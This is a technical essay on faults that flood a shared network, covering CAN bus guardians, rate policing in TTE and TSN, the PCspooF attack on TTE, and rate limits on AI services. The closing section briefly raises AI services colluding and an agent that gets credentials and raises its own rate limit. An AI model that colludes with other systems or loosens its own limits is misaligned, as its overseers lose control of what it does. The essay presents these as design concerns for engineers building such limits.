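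*Maximizing fault tolerance in a low-s WaP data network* (Driscoll, Hall and Varadarajan, 2012) reports that BRAIN originally tolerated two passive failures, such as nodes that stop forwarding, or one passive failure and one active failure, which could be Byzantine. A later version tolerates two active failures. Double faults are a particular concern in a ring because a faulty node's neighbour may also be faulty and fail to guard it. *Dual Fault-tolerant Network Using Guardian Interlocking* (Hall and Driscoll, 2020), a Honeywell patent application, addresses this problem by linking the guardian functions of adjacent nodes.

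The ring saves hardware by having every node do more work. A node that loses power in a star only stops sending its own frames, but in BRAIN it also stops forwarding frames from other nodes. If two adjacent nodes lose power, frames can't pass that point and have to go the other way around the ring. A second such gap elsewhere would split the ring. Frames also take longer to reach distant nodes as the ring grows. Hall and colleagues propose BRAIN for the sensors and actuators on a jet engine, where there are few nodes and heat makes every additional electronic box expensive.

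## Guardians for networks without a timetable

The guardians described so far compare a node's transmissions with a schedule. An event-triggered network has no schedule, so a guardian can be given a message's maximum rate, such as once every 10 ms, but not the time the next one is due. AFDX switches can discard surplus frames before they do harm, but on a shared bus a surplus frame delays the other nodes as soon as it appears.

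CAN is the most important network without a timetable. According to *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026), CAN and its faster variant CAN FD are still the most widely used networks in vehicles, and CAN is also used in lifts, medical devices and some aircraft systems.

### How CAN decides which node sends

A CAN node with a message to send waits until the bus is quiet and then transmits the message's identifier, which has 11 bits in the standard format. A 0 on the bus overrides a 1. Each node reads the bus as it sends, and a node that sends a 1 but reads a 0 stops sending.

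Suppose two nodes start sending messages 256 and 512 at the same moment. In binary, these numbers are 00100000000 and 01000000000. The first bits are equal, but at the second bit the node with message 512 sends a 1, reads a 0 and stops. The other node continues sending its frame undamaged, and the node that stopped tries again when the bus is next quiet.

Davis, Burns and colleagues calculate in *Controller Area Network (CAN) schedulability analysis* (2007) that a frame with 8 bytes of data takes up to 135 bits. At 500 kbit/s, a common speed for engine and chassis networks, that is 0.27 ms. No node can interrupt a frame once it has won arbitration, so even the most urgent message may have to wait 0.27 ms.

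A node that sends message 0 without pause puts about 3,700 frames a second on the bus and never loses to another message. A node that repeats a higher-numbered message does less damage, but the fault may be harder to recognize because part of the car's electronics would lose its data while the rest worked almost normally. In an example from *MichiCAN*, by Pesé, Gozubuyuk and colleagues, a node repeats message 409. Message 512 never gets through, but message 256 waits for one frame at most.

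### Why CAN's own checks miss the fault

CAN has a way of removing faulty nodes. Each node keeps a counter that rises by 8 when one of its transmissions fails and falls by 1 when one succeeds. The node disconnects itself when the counter reaches 256, so 32 failures in a row are enough. But a babbler that sends well-formed frames has no failures, so its counter stays at zero.

Navet and Simonot-Lion (2005), in *Fault Tolerant Services for Safe In-Car Embedded Systems*, consider self-diagnosis by each node to be CAN's main weakness in containing faults, because a node that holds the line at 0 may never detect its own fault. They describe star and ring versions of CAN that can cut off such a node, but these designs don't protect against a node that sends correct frames more often than its designers intended. TTCAN, a version of CAN with a timetable, doesn't solve the problem either, because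 it reserves some periods for scheduled messages but leaves others to ordinary arbitration and has no guardian in the node.

### The guardian of Broster and Burns

In 2001, Broster and Burns proposed a guardian for networks without a timetable. They count a node as babbling if it sends even one message too early, whatever the message contains, because one early message can delay others by more than the designers calculated.

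For each message, the guardian needs the period T and the longest time Q that the message can wait before it gets onto the bus. Q is the message's worst-case response time minus the frame's transmission time. The guardian can detect when a message appears on the bus, but not when the program released it. A message that appears at 100 ms could have been released at that moment or up to Q earlier.

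The guardian therefore works with the earliest release time that fits what it has seen:

first message: estimate = time on the bus − Q

later messages: estimate = the later of (previous estimate + T) and (time on the bus − Q)

A message is early if it appears before the previous estimate plus T. The table shows a correct node with a period of 10 ms and a Q of 2 ms.

| Actual release (ms) | Time on the bus (ms) | Guardian's estimate (ms) | Accepts the next message from (ms) | Next actual release (ms) |
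|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 108.0 | 110 |
| 110 | 111.5 | 109.5 | 119.5 | 120 |
| 120 | 120.3 | 119.5 | 129.5 | 130 |
| 130 | 132.0 | 130.0 | 140.0 | 140 |

At first the guardian would accept a message 2 ms too early. It can't open later, because the first message might have been released at 98 ms and delayed, in which case the next could properly appear at 108 ms. The guardian's estimate of the release times improves whenever other traffic delays a message, and becomes exact once a message has waited the full 2 ms.

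A guardian that controls the node's bus driver keeps an early message off the bus. A guardian that only listens to the bus and shuts the node down through a separate wire requires no change to the node's electronics, but it can act only after the first wrong frame has gone out.

The rule can reject a correct message when the one before it was late. Suppose a busy processor delays the second message until 113 ms. The guardian moves its estimate to 111 ms and then rejects everything before 121 ms, although the third message may properly appear at 120 ms. Late messages are much more common than babbling nodes, so Broster and Burns add a second version of the rule with a wider window. This version uses D, the difference between the shortest and longest queueing delays seen so far. The window opens Q − D before the expected release and closes 2Q − D after it. Once D equals Q, the window is exactly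 the period in which a correct message can appear.

Broster and Burns state that a message can be at most Q too early without being detected. For the wider window, their formula seems to allow twice that. After the first message in the table, D is zero and the window opens at 106 ms, 4 ms before the next release. The error is still bounded and shrinks as D grows.

Like the schedule-based guardians, this one is vulnerable to clock drift and can itself fail. It also relies on the first message being correct, so Broster and Burns suggest a self-test at startup, when a wrong message can do no harm.

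### How much gets through, and what it delays

A babbling node can exploit the guardian's uncertainty only once. In the example, it can send at 100 ms and again at 108 ms, but the next estimates are then 108, 118 and 128 ms, so its later frames must keep to the 10 ms period. A correct node releases 100 of these messages a second. The babbler gets 101 through in the first second and 100 in each later second, compared with 3,700 without a guardian. The first version of the rule is mathematically equivalent to the frame-based token bucket from AFDX, with Q as the jitter allowance.

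Because the excess has a limit, engineers can include it when they calculate how long other messages may have to wait. On CAN, the longest wait of a message is the time for one less urgent frame that may already be on the bus, plus the time for all the more urgent frames that can get in first. Each of the more urgent messages contributes at most

(wait + J + one bit time) / T

frames, rounded up, where J is the jitter of that message. The wait appears in its own formula, so engineers start with a low value and repeat the calculation until the result stops changing. To allow for a babbler behind a guardian, they add Q to J.

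Suppose a less urgent message waits at most 8.5 ms when nothing is faulty. The 10 ms message in the example, which has no other jitter, contributes

(8.5 + 0.002) / 10, rounded up = 1 frame

If its node babbles, the guardian's 2 ms of uncertainty changes this to

(8.5 + 2 + 0.002) / 10, rounded up = 2 frames

One extra frame passes and lengthens the wait by 0.27 ms, to 8.77 ms. Repeating the calculation with 8.77 ms gives two frames again, if no other message becomes due in the extra time. Including the frame's own 0.27 ms, the response time rises from 8.77 to 9.04 ms, or about 3 percent. If the original wait had been 7 ms, the babbler would have added nothing. An uncertainty of 4 ms, which the wider window may require, still gives two frames.

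The designers can thus promise that one babbling node will not make any other node miss a deadline, even though the guardian doesn't catch every wrong message. In *An Analysable Bus-Guardian for Event-Triggered Communication* (2003), Broster and Burns applied the method to CAN. They say that undetected frames have a small effect, and that the overhead of including them in the calculation is low enough for practical use. The overhead grows with the number of messages a node sends. A node with ten such messages could get one extra frame through on each, which would add 2.7 ms.

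The promise also depends on the formula for response times, and the version in use when Broster and Burns wrote was wrong. Davis and colleagues give an example with three messages, A, B and C, whose frames each take 1 ms. The old analysis put C's longest response time at 3 ms, within its deadline of 3.25 ms. But while C is being sent, new copies of A and B can queue behind it and delay the next C, which then takes 3.5 ms. The corrected analysis checks several successive copies of a message where necessary. It handles jitter as the old analysis did, so engineers can still include the guardian's excess.

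A small excess matters more on a busy network. Davis and colleagues report that car makers typically kept CAN buses at no more than 30 or 40 percent load until they could calculate response times, which let them raise the load to about 80 percent.

### Limits built into the node's electronics

*Overcoming Babbling-Idiot Failures in CAN Networks* (Buja, Pimentel and Zuccollo, 2007) proposes another bus guardian, for FlexCAN, an architecture that adds fault tolerance to CAN. The paper presents the guardian as simple, which matters for cost in mass-produced cars.

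A cheaper option is to put the limit into the CAN controller, the circuit that assembles the node's frames. *CAN Disabler* (Kurachi, Pyun and colleagues, 2026), apparently written about ten years before its release, describes such a controller. The controller stores a list of the messages its node may send and a minimum interval for each. When the node's program requests a transmission, the controller checks the list and the time since the last request, and discards requests that come too soon. The first request always passes the interval check because it starts the timer.

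The check takes at most 6.25 µs, about the time needed to send three bits at 500 kbit/s. It adds 3,106 logic elements, which more than doubles the controller's size to 5,374. The controller times the request rather than the frame's appearance on the bus, so queueing doesn't affect the measurement. Kurachi and colleagues designed the check to stop a program that has gone wrong, and it should do that. But because it shares a chip with the controller it limits, it may not stop a faulty controller.

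A fixed minimum interval is also a cruder test than the window of Broster and Burns. If a program's timing can vary by 2 ms, the designers must set the interval for a 10 ms message at 8 ms, or the controller will discard correct messages. A babbler can then send a frame every 8 ms indefinitely, or 125 frames a second. The window rule tolerates the same variation but allows only one extra frame in total.

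Kurachi and colleagues warn that limits on individual messages may not prevent flooding if a node sends many different messages. Eight messages of 0.27 ms, each with a minimum interval of 2 ms, would need 2.16 ms of bus time every 2 ms. The node could fill the bus without breaking any of its limits, so designers have to check the total as well.

### Removing the babbler from the bus

MichiCAN, from 2025, is software that needs no extra hardware and lets the other nodes use CAN's error counter to disconnect the babbler. Each node reads the number of an incoming message bit by bit. If the number is the node's own, or is lower than its own and not on the list of legitimate messages, the node deliberately corrupts the frame. Each corrupted frame raises the babbler's counter by 8, and after 32 in a row the babbler disconnects.

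Pesé and colleagues tested this on a prototype network and in a real car, and report that it removed attackers without disturbing critical traffic. However, it stops only some babbling faults. A node that sends its own legitimate message far too often passes both checks, because the message's number is on the list and belongs to no other node. The removal may also be temporary, because CAN allows a disconnected node to return after it has detected 128 stretches of 11 quiet bits, which takes at least 2.8 ms at 500 kbit/s. A node with a permanent fault could then start babbling again.

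### Allowing for legitimate bursts

A limit on message frequency must block a babbling node but not a correct one that suddenly has a lot to report. Suppose a sensor normally sends once every 10 ms but may send a burst of five messages in an emergency. A guardian that enforces the 10 ms period blocks four of them when the other nodes need them. If it admits all five, a babbling node can also send five, and less urgent messages may wait at least 1.08 ms longer.

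Broster and Burns choose to admit doubtful messages and include the extra traffic in the calculation. This seems the better choice when the excess is one frame, particularly if the guardian shuts down the whole node after an early message. Longer legitimate bursts require designers to reserve more capacity, because they must allow for a babbler whose traffic matches the longest burst.

Some car networks now use a token bucket for this, often called a leaky bucket. The chipmaker NXP builds one into a CAN transceiver, the part that connects a node to the wires, and counts each frame against the limit according to its size. Li (2023), in *Protecting CAN XL Protocol from Denial-of-Service Attacks*, points out that this approach is less attractive for a zonal gateway, a computer that relays traffic for a whole section of the car. Because the gateway sends many kinds of message, a single bucket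 would have to be large enough for all their bursts together, and a faulty gateway could use the whole allowance for one urgent message. Li's design for CAN XL, a newer version of CAN with frames of up to 2,048 data bytes, arranges several buckets in a tree and controls each type of frame separately. In simulations and hardware tests, it blocked floods without delaying normal traffic.

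## Critical and ordinary traffic on one Ethernet, and the problem of a hostile device

AFDX limits how much each computer may send, and bus guardians limit when each may send. Time-Triggered Ethernet (TTE) does both in the same switch and lets ordinary Ethernet equipment use the leftover capacity. A spacecraft can run its life support and a university's experiment over the same cables, which saves weight and money. But the switch has to protect critical computers from equipment not built to the same standard, and in 2022 researchers showed that a hostile device could get around that protection.

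### Three kinds of traffic in one switch

TTTech developed TTE from 2004 onwards in joint research with the Vienna University of Technology. *Security Analysis and Improvements of Time-Triggered Ethernet* (Hagl, 2024) lists NASA's Orion capsule, the European launcher Ariane 6, the Sikorsky S-97 Raider helicopter and Vestas wind turbines among TTE's uses. The table shows the three kinds of traffic, highest priority first.

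| Traffic | What the switch enforces | What the sender can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Time-triggered | Arrival at the scheduled time | Fixed delivery time, almost no jitter |
| Rate-constrained | AFDX limits on each virtual link | A longest delay |
| Best-effort | Only leftover capacity | Nothing |

The switch has an acceptance window for each scheduled frame. ECSS's *Time Triggered Ethernet* (2020), a draft standard for European spacecraft, defines this window as the interval in which the switch expects the frame. If the flight manager from the AFDX examples sends its 625-byte frame at a scheduled moment every 8 ms, and all clocks agree to within 5 µs, the window must be at least 10 µs wide. If the flight manager babbles, its frames start 51.6 µs apart, so at most one can start inside a 10 µs window, and in about four cycles out of five none does. An AFDX switch would admit about one frame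 per cycle.

The switch also drops any time-triggered frame that isn't in its schedule, so an ordinary device can't promote its traffic by labelling it as critical. A central guardian does the same job, but the switch can do it for many senders at once because each has its own cable.

Frames that pass these checks still have to share the outgoing cables. *PCSPOOF* (Loveless, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes two protections. The switch reserves time windows on each cable for scheduled frames, and it stores scheduled and best-effort frames in separate buffers, so a flood of best-effort frames can fill only its own buffer. In real systems, scheduled traffic usually takes 10 to 20 Mbit/s of a 100 Mbit/s line. If scheduled traffic takes 20 Mbit/s and rate-constrained traffic takes 10, a device that floods the port at full speed gets at most 70 Mbit/s through, and the switch discards the rest.

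A long frame already on the cable can still be in the way when a window opens. At 100 Mbit/s, a full-size frame takes 123 µs, and the switch can't send two frames at once. ECSS lists three ways of dealing with this:

- With preemption, the switch breaks off the long frame and sends the scheduled one.
- With shuffling, the scheduled frame waits until the long one has finished.
- With media reservation, the switch doesn't start a frame that can't finish before the window opens.

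Media reservation gives exact timing without destroying any frames, but it can leave the cable idle for up to 123 µs before each window. With one window per millisecond, that could waste as much as 12 percent of the line's capacity. Shuffling wastes no capacity, but it can add as much as 123 µs of jitter at every switch.

### The clock behind the schedule

All of this depends on the devices sharing a common time. Several end systems, called synchronization masters, regularly send their clock values to certain switches, called compression masters. These switches average the values and send the result to every TTE device, which uses it to correct its clock.

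Hagl says that under TTE's single-failure hypothesis this requires four synchronization masters, and two compression masters on separate copies of the network. The system then survives either one synchronization master that sends arbitrary values or the loss of one compression master. But a compression master must never send arbitrary values, so the TTE standard requires it to consist of two processors that check each other. The compression master sends a synchronization message only if both processors agree on the content.

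The other devices trust these messages completely. Some messages indicate that the network has lost its common time, and a device that receives one drops its synchronization and tries to rejoin. AFDX policing does not depend on these messages, because a token bucket needs only the switch's own clock.

### An aerospace profile for Time-Sensitive Networking

Time-Sensitive Networking (TSN), a set of open Ethernet standards, offers much the same combination of scheduled and rate-limited traffic. The standards serve car makers, factories and recording studios as well as aircraft, so they contain far more options than any one network needs. Two suppliers could therefore both follow TSN and still build incompatible equipment.

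The standards bodies IEEE and SAE therefore wrote a profile, named both IEEE 802.1DP and SAE AS6675, which selects the options for aerospace and sets the defaults. According to the project's official page, IEEE 802.1's *P802.1DP*, work began in December 2020 and the standard appeared on 7 November 2025.

Jabbar, who edited the standard, wrote in a 2024 overview of the draft that the committee started from 12 detailed use cases, including airliners, military aircraft, helicopters and satellites (Jabbar, in *TSN Profile for Aerospace*). The committee defined two families of equipment, each with a type 1 and a type 2 that differ in capability.

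| | Asynchronous | Synchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cycle | Over 50 ms | About 1 ms |
| Common clock | Not required | Required |
| Sensitive to | Delay | Delay and jitter |
| Traffic | One level of criticality | Mixed levels |

An asynchronous network therefore resembles AFDX, and a synchronous one resembles TTE. For the synchronous types, the draft relied on a separate fault-tolerant time standard that was still in preparation.

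Configuration is central and static in both families. An engineering tool works out the settings for the whole aircraft and produces a file for every switch and end system. Frames follow fixed paths, and devices don't negotiate for capacity during flight, so a faulty computer can't obtain a larger allowance. As with AFDX, however, an error in the design data can reach every switch.

Adoption is at an early stage. In IEEE SA's *Time-Sensitive Networking for Aerospace Onboard Ethernet Communications*, a manager at GE Aerospace welcomes the standard as a replacement for "custom, one-off network designs" and says the company looks forward to bringing it into its customers' next-generation platforms, but the article names no aircraft. Jabbar expects aerospace networks to stay in service for 20 to 50 years, so AFDX and TTE will probably remain in use alongside the new standard for decades.

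### Filter, gate and flow meter

The profile requires per-stream filtering and policing, a TSN function that IEEE standardized in 2017. A stream is TSN's counterpart to a virtual link. Each arriving frame passes through three stages before it can join a queue for an outgoing cable.

*Impact of Packet Loss and Timing Errors on Scheduled Periodic Traffic* (2025) explains that the switch goes through a list of filters and uses the first one that matches the frame's stream and priority. The filter can reject a frame that is too large, and it determines which gate and which meter the frame goes to next. Designers can end the list with a filter that matches everything and connect it to a gate that never opens, so that the switch discards every undeclared frame. This filter has to come last because, at the top of the list, it would make the switch discard all traffic.

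The gate opens and closes on a timetable, and the switch drops any frame that arrives while the gate is closed. Operators can also limit how many bytes pass each time the gate opens, as *The TSN Building Blocks in Linux* (2022) describes. A gate that opens for 100 µs on a 100 Mbit/s line could let through 1,250 bytes. With a limit of 625 bytes, it would admit one of the flight manager's frames and stop the next. On a network without a common clock, designers can leave the gate open permanently and rely on the last stage.

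That stage, the flow meter, is a token bucket with two rates. It passes frames within the first rate. If a frame exceeds the first rate but not the second, the meter may pass it with a mark that lets later switches discard it when they are busy. The meter drops frames that exceed the second rate.

The function is no longer limited to specialized equipment. Linux has supported it since kernel version 5.8, and a few network chips can perform it in hardware.

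### Discarding the excess or blocking the sender

AFDX discards only the excess traffic. In TSN, according to *P4-PSFP* (2023), a switch can either drop only the frames that break the rules or block the whole stream after a violation.

Blocking a babbling device's stream works better than discarding only the excess, which still lets some of the babble through. If the flight manager babbles and the switch blocks its stream, the display receives nothing, which is much easier to detect than partial babble. Blocking also frees the capacity for other traffic.

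However, blocking turns a small fault into a complete loss of the stream. Suppose the designers set the jitter allowance slightly too low, so that one correct frame in a million arrives too early. On a stream with a frame every 8 ms, this happens about once every 2.2 hours. The display misses only one update if the switch discards the early frame, but if the switch blocks the stream, the display gets no data from the flight manager until someone lifts the block, which could be after landing. A duplicate network might not help, because the same early frame goes out on both networks and could cause the stream to be blocked on both.

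Blocking also lets a hostile device shut off another computer's stream if it can send even one frame that appears to belong to that stream. Binding each stream to one input port, as AFDX does, prevents this as long as the switch works correctly.

For functions that an aircraft needs continuously, discarding the excess seems the better default. Designers can still use the discarded frames as a warning. *Network Anomaly Detection in Cars* (2021) points out that the gates and meters must match the declared traffic exactly. If they do, they never discard a correct sender's frames, so every discarded frame is a sign that something is wrong. A monitoring program could count these frames and shut off the sender only after several violations, or only if a backup is available.

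### What one hostile device achieved

*Ultra-Low Latency (ULL) Networks* (2018) recommends per-stream policing against hostile devices as well as software bugs. Policing stops a hostile device from flooding the network, but the case of TTE shows that such a device can attack in other ways.

TTE's designers intended the separation between critical and ordinary traffic to hold no matter what a best-effort device did. Loveless and colleagues write that system designers rely on this separation when they buy best-effort devices from cheaper and less trusted suppliers, relax the security requirements for them and leave them out of safety reviews. On NASA spacecraft, for example, university groups often supply the experiments and students operate them, and NASA doesn't include the experiments when it certifies the vehicle.

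The researchers broke the separation with an attack they named PCspooF. A single hostile best-effort device, connected to only one copy of the network, could make scheduled devices lose synchronization for up to a second. Each successful attempt also caused about 20 scheduled messages in a row to be lost, even though the sender transmitted every message over all copies of the network.

The number 20 is partly a result of the test setup, in which the sender kept a queue of waiting messages. The loss was about the same whether it sent 5 or 40 messages a second, apparently because the devices empty their buffers when they lose synchronization. A program that sends only its latest value would probably lose fewer. The interruptions were still serious. Messages due every 25 ms arrived up to 65 ms apart, while Loveless and colleagues cite limits of 40 to 50 ms for some aircraft and car controls.

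They also tried the attack in a simulated space mission on a real avionics test bed, using parts of Orion's flight software. The capsule docked with another spacecraft as planned when there was no attack. When the attack disturbed the network roughly every 16 seconds, the capsule passed about 115 metres below its target and drifted away.

### The assumption that failed

Formal verification had already shown that TTE's synchronization works with one malicious TTE end system and any number of malicious best-effort devices. That result evidently depends on the assumption that a best-effort device can affect a switch only through the frames it sends, which the switch checks. The hostile device also disturbed the switch electrically through its network cable, and the switch then sent a false synchronization message. The other devices accepted the message because it seemed to come from a compression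 master.

The proof for the central guardian has a similar gap, because it assumes that a failed guardian passes nothing on. In the PCspooF tests, the switch had not failed in the usual sense, since it worked normally before and after the disturbance.

Copies of the network protect messages, but they didn't help here because they all follow the same clock. A device that loses synchronization loses its place in the schedule on every copy. Running the same program on several computers doesn't necessarily help either, because a false message between two switches can reach several of them at once. Fault-tolerant TTE also needs at least three working synchronization masters. If too many drop out, the whole network loses its common time, including devices that never received the false message.

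### Repairs and their status

Optical fibre can't carry electrical interference into a switch, and isolators between the cable and the switch can block it, so either would stop this attack. But most TTE systems use copper, which is cheaper and more durable than fibre, and isolators add weight and another part that can fail.

Designers can also put best-effort devices and compression masters on opposite sides of the network. False messages then arrive by a path that no genuine one would take, so the receivers ignore them. This needs no new type of equipment, but it may require long cables and may be impossible in a network with few switches. Kasikci, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan (2022) that some of the repairs could be quick and cheap.

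Authenticating the synchronization messages would be a more thorough fix, because a receiver could then check where they came from. The TTE devices of the time did not support this. Hagl adds that MACsec, the usual method for Ethernet, delays the first frame after power-up and leaves frames unprotected while they are inside a switch. Signing the synchronization messages would avoid the second problem, but every device that sends them would have to store a secret key.

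The researchers disclosed the attack to NASA, the European Space Agency, Northrop Grumman and Airbus, among others. All of them took it seriously, and several were making changes by the time the paper appeared. TTTech was working on new hardware, configurations and software tools.

The SAE committee responsible for the TTE standard planned to allow synchronization messages as long as the largest Ethernet frame, because receivers that expect messages of that length would reject the false ones. The revised standard, SAE's *AS6802A Time-Triggered Ethernet*, came out in February 2023, but its public summary doesn't mention longer messages. A year later, Hagl still described a synchronization message with 28 bytes of content, so the change had apparently not taken effect. Hagl proposed 11 security measures for TTE networks but tested none of them on real equipment.

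TSN has the same problem, because its schedules also need a common clock. Fischer (2026), in *Paper accepted at IFIP Networking 2026*, summarizes large simulations of attacks on TSN's usual synchronization protocol. Even small manipulations of the time could spread through the network and make messages miss their deadlines. The aerospace profile's work on fault-tolerant time may reduce this danger, but a system that tolerates broken clocks doesn't necessarily tolerate an attacker.

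### Why attackers break the calculations

The probabilities behind a fault hypothesis depend on units failing independently. But an attacker who finds a weakness in one unit can use it on every unit of the same design at once. Hagl concludes that it is then impossible to set an upper limit on the number of affected components, and that identical spare equipment adds little security.

An attacker can also deliberately cause events that random faults rarely produce. A broken transmitter almost never produces a valid checksum by accident, but an attacker can calculate one. An attacker could also shift the TTP/C guardian's timing by a small step in every round, which a random fault is unlikely to do.

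Simple mechanisms suffer less from this. Hagl identified 45 threats to TTE networks, of which 26 apply to rate-constrained traffic, 33 to best-effort traffic and 37 to time-triggered traffic. As Hagl acknowledges, the totals depend on how one divides the threats and don't measure how serious each one is. But the number for rate-constrained traffic is low for a good reason. Switches police this traffic without outside help, so an attacker can't disable the policing by attacking the clock. A schedule controls traffic more tightly than a rate limit, but it depends on a clock that an attacker can target.

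### A guardian that resets its node

SyncGuard, the 2023 guardian that gets its time messages through its own node, does not depend on the network's protocol, so engineers could use the same certified guardian on several kinds of network. But a hostile node can withhold the messages, replay old ones or delay each one slightly.

The guardians detect this by exchanging reports that carry an authentication code, which the nodes can pass on but can't forge. Each guardian counts missing reports, reports that conflict with its own view, and guardians that report that its node's last message arrived outside its slot. If the total exceeds F, the number of faults the system must tolerate, the guardian resets its node to a known good state. When F is 1, a single missing report doesn't trigger a reset, since another node may have crashed, but two problems in the same cycle do.

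The guardian also resets its node at scheduled times, even if nothing seems wrong. An intruder who behaves perfectly until the right moment therefore loses control of the node regularly. Other nodes have to take over the work during a reset, so *A Network-Agnostic Approach to Enforcing Collision-Free Time-Triggered Communication* calculates the size of a group that does the same job as

N = 2F + K + 1

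where K is the number of nodes that may reset at the same time. To tolerate one fault with one node resetting, the group needs four nodes. If a reset takes 5 seconds and the nodes take turns, each node gets its turn every 20 seconds. The scheme is safe only if an attacker needs at least 25 seconds to take over two of the four, because the paper adds the length of one reset as a margin.

A report of 239 bits, or about 30 bytes, accompanies every message. Two thirds of it is the authentication code. The reports take around 13 percent of the space in frames with 240 bytes for data, as on TTP or FlexRay, and 2 percent in Ethernet frames with 1,500 bytes.

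A simpler version, SyncGuardLite, sends no reports and instead leaves longer gaps between slots. A hostile node can then mislead its guardian a little more each time the clocks synchronize, until the next reset. The gap has to be long enough for the largest error that can build up:

gap = π + the larger of π and n × κ

Here π is the normal clock difference, κ is the largest correction that the guardian accepts at one time, and n is the number of corrections a hostile node can falsify before its next reset. Suppose π is 5 µs, κ is 1 µs and the clocks synchronize every 6 ms. If the node resets every second and an attacker needs 0.4 seconds to take it over again, n is 0.6 s / 6 ms = 100. The gap is then 105 µs, compared with 10 µs if the node can't mislead its guardian. With one slot per millisecond, the longer gaps take up almost another 10 percent of the bus's time. More frequent resets would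 shorten them, so this version suits small nodes that restart quickly.

Both versions rest on the strong assumptions that a guardian can fail only by silencing its node and that an attacker needs some minimum time to get back in after a reset. A reset removes the intruder but not the weakness the intruder exploited, so the paper also relies on making the nodes different from each other and hard to analyse. If more than F faults occur in one cycle, all the guardians reset their nodes together. The paper defends this as a way to return the system to a safe state, but an aircraft in flight might not be able to wait 5 seconds for its controls.

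SyncGuard would also have been little help against PCspooF, because the attacking device was built to be hostile and had no good state to return to.

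## Rate and channel limits now used on AI services

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded kind of task on request, for people or for other AI systems. Many companies sell access to these systems over the internet, and they face a version of the babbling idiot problem. OpenAI warns that one customer who sends too many requests could slow its service for everyone else. Most limits in use today are commercial responses to that problem. An earlier proposal to build advanced AI out of many limited services deals more with the information each service has than with how much it sends.

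### Many bounded services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes that very capable AI could be a large collection of services. One might translate, another might design machine parts, and others would develop new services. Researchers who worried about very capable AI had mostly pictured a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Together, the services could do everything that agent could, although no one service would need every ability. Sotala (2020) defines a service as something that delivers bounded results, using bounded resources, in a bounded time.

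Translation fits this definition well. It takes broad knowledge of the world, but the job ends once the text is translated, so the system gains nothing by gathering resources for later. Drexler adds that unneeded abilities use computing power, so developers who optimize a system for one task will tend to remove them.

Drexler recommends controlling communication between services at their boundaries. Developers may not understand a neural network's inner workings, but they can choose what information it receives and monitor what it passes on. For example, if service A never receives a customer's address, service B can't learn it from A, however the two encode their messages. B might still infer the address from other data, and Drexler concedes that inference can blur such limits.

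He also says it is harder for AI systems to collude when there are many of them, with different histories and aims, and each sees little of what the others do. It also helps if they start each problem without memories of the last one.

These measures limit information rather than the rate of messages, so a faulty service could repeat a harmless request a thousand times a second without violating any of them. Drexler also warns that linked services could behave like an agent that nobody designed, and calls for more study of when this happens.

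### Who enforces the limits

Today's limits apply to single requests and to agents, which are AI models that work through a task by themselves using tools such as a web browser. The model's provider enforces some of these limits, and the customer's software enforces others.

| Limit | Who enforces it | Is the enforcer independent of the limited system? | What happens to the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
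| Requests and tokens per minute | Provider | Yes | Provider refuses it |
| Provider's monthly spending cap | Provider | Yes | All use stops until the next month or a higher cap |
| Customer's own limit for part of its account | Usually the provider, at the customer's setting | Yes, unless the limited program can change the setting | Provider refuses it |
| Step limit (most actions per task) | Program that runs the agent | Of the model, but not of that program | The task ends |
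| List of permitted tools or destinations | Program that runs the agent, or a separate network device | Only if the device is separate | The call fails |
| Circuit breaker (stops calls to a failing service) | Usually the calling program | Of the failing service, but not of the caller | Calls fail without leaving the caller |
| Outbound bandwidth limit | The model owner's security systems | Depends on how well the owner separates them | Security systems can block it |

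### Requests and tokens per minute

Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, averaging about four characters in English. These are unrelated to the tokens in a token bucket. A request can contain ten tokens or several hundred thousand, so providers limit both the number of requests and the number of tokens. In an example from OpenAI, a customer may send 20 requests and 150,000 tokens per minute. A customer who sends 20 very short requests in a minute reaches the request limit after using only a small share of the allowed tokens.

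Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate limits for the text a model reads and the text it writes, which depend on the customer's usage tier. The standard limits for the model Claude Fable 5.2 are as follows.

| Tier | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | $500 |
| Build | 10,000 | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | $1,000 |
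| Scale | 13,000 | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | $200,000 |

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a token bucket, as an AFDX switch does for each virtual link. The bucket may hold much less than a minute's allowance. For example, Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second, and can then refuse part of a burst of ten even if the customer has sent nothing else that minute. A bucket that held a full minute's allowance would let all ten through, but it would also let a runaway program send 60 requests at once and almost 120 in the first minute.

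OpenAI and Google describe similar limits without using the term "token bucket". Google's daily request quota resets at midnight Pacific time, so a program could use one day's quota just before midnight and the next day's just after, as far as its per-minute limit allows.

AI services have a problem that AFDX doesn't, because nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has finished it. Anthropic counts output tokens against the customer's allowance as the model produces them. OpenAI counts the larger of two figures, the maximum answer length set by the customer and an estimate based on the length of the request. If the larger figure is 10,000 tokens and the model writes 200, OpenAI deducts 10,000 tokens from the allowance and Anthropic deducts 200. OpenAI's method wastes allowance, but it fixes the deduction before the model starts work.

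When a customer exceeds a limit, the provider refuses the request with error 429, the web's standard code for too many requests, and often states how long to wait. The check happens on the provider's side, so a faulty program can't skip it. The original provider may run the check even when customers buy the service through another company. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, states that Anthropic manages the rate limits for the Claude platform there.

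OpenAI also counts failed requests toward the limit, so a program that keeps resending them may lock itself out completely. A babbling AFDX sender, by contrast, keeps its normal share of bandwidth.

### Sharing one customer's allowance

These limits separate customers from each other better than they separate one customer's programs. Anthropic sets its limits for the whole organization, which can divide its account into workspaces. In Anthropic's example, an organization with 40,000 input tokens per minute limits one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. If the customer sets no workspace limits, any workspace can use the entire 40,000. Workspace limits can also add up to more than the organization's total. If three workspaces are limited to 30,000 each, two of them can use the whole allowance and leave none for the third.

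A customer who wants to protect every workspace must set workspace limits that add up to no more than the organization's limit. Even then, workspaces may get less than their limits, since Anthropic describes its limits as maximums, not guaranteed minimums, and Google states that actual capacity may vary.

The protection also depends on who can change the settings. Customers can set Anthropic's workspace limits through software, so an agent that obtained the necessary credentials could raise its own limit up to the organization's. Changing an OpenAI spending limit requires permission to manage the organization or project it applies to, and an agent shouldn't have that permission.

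### Limits on sudden growth

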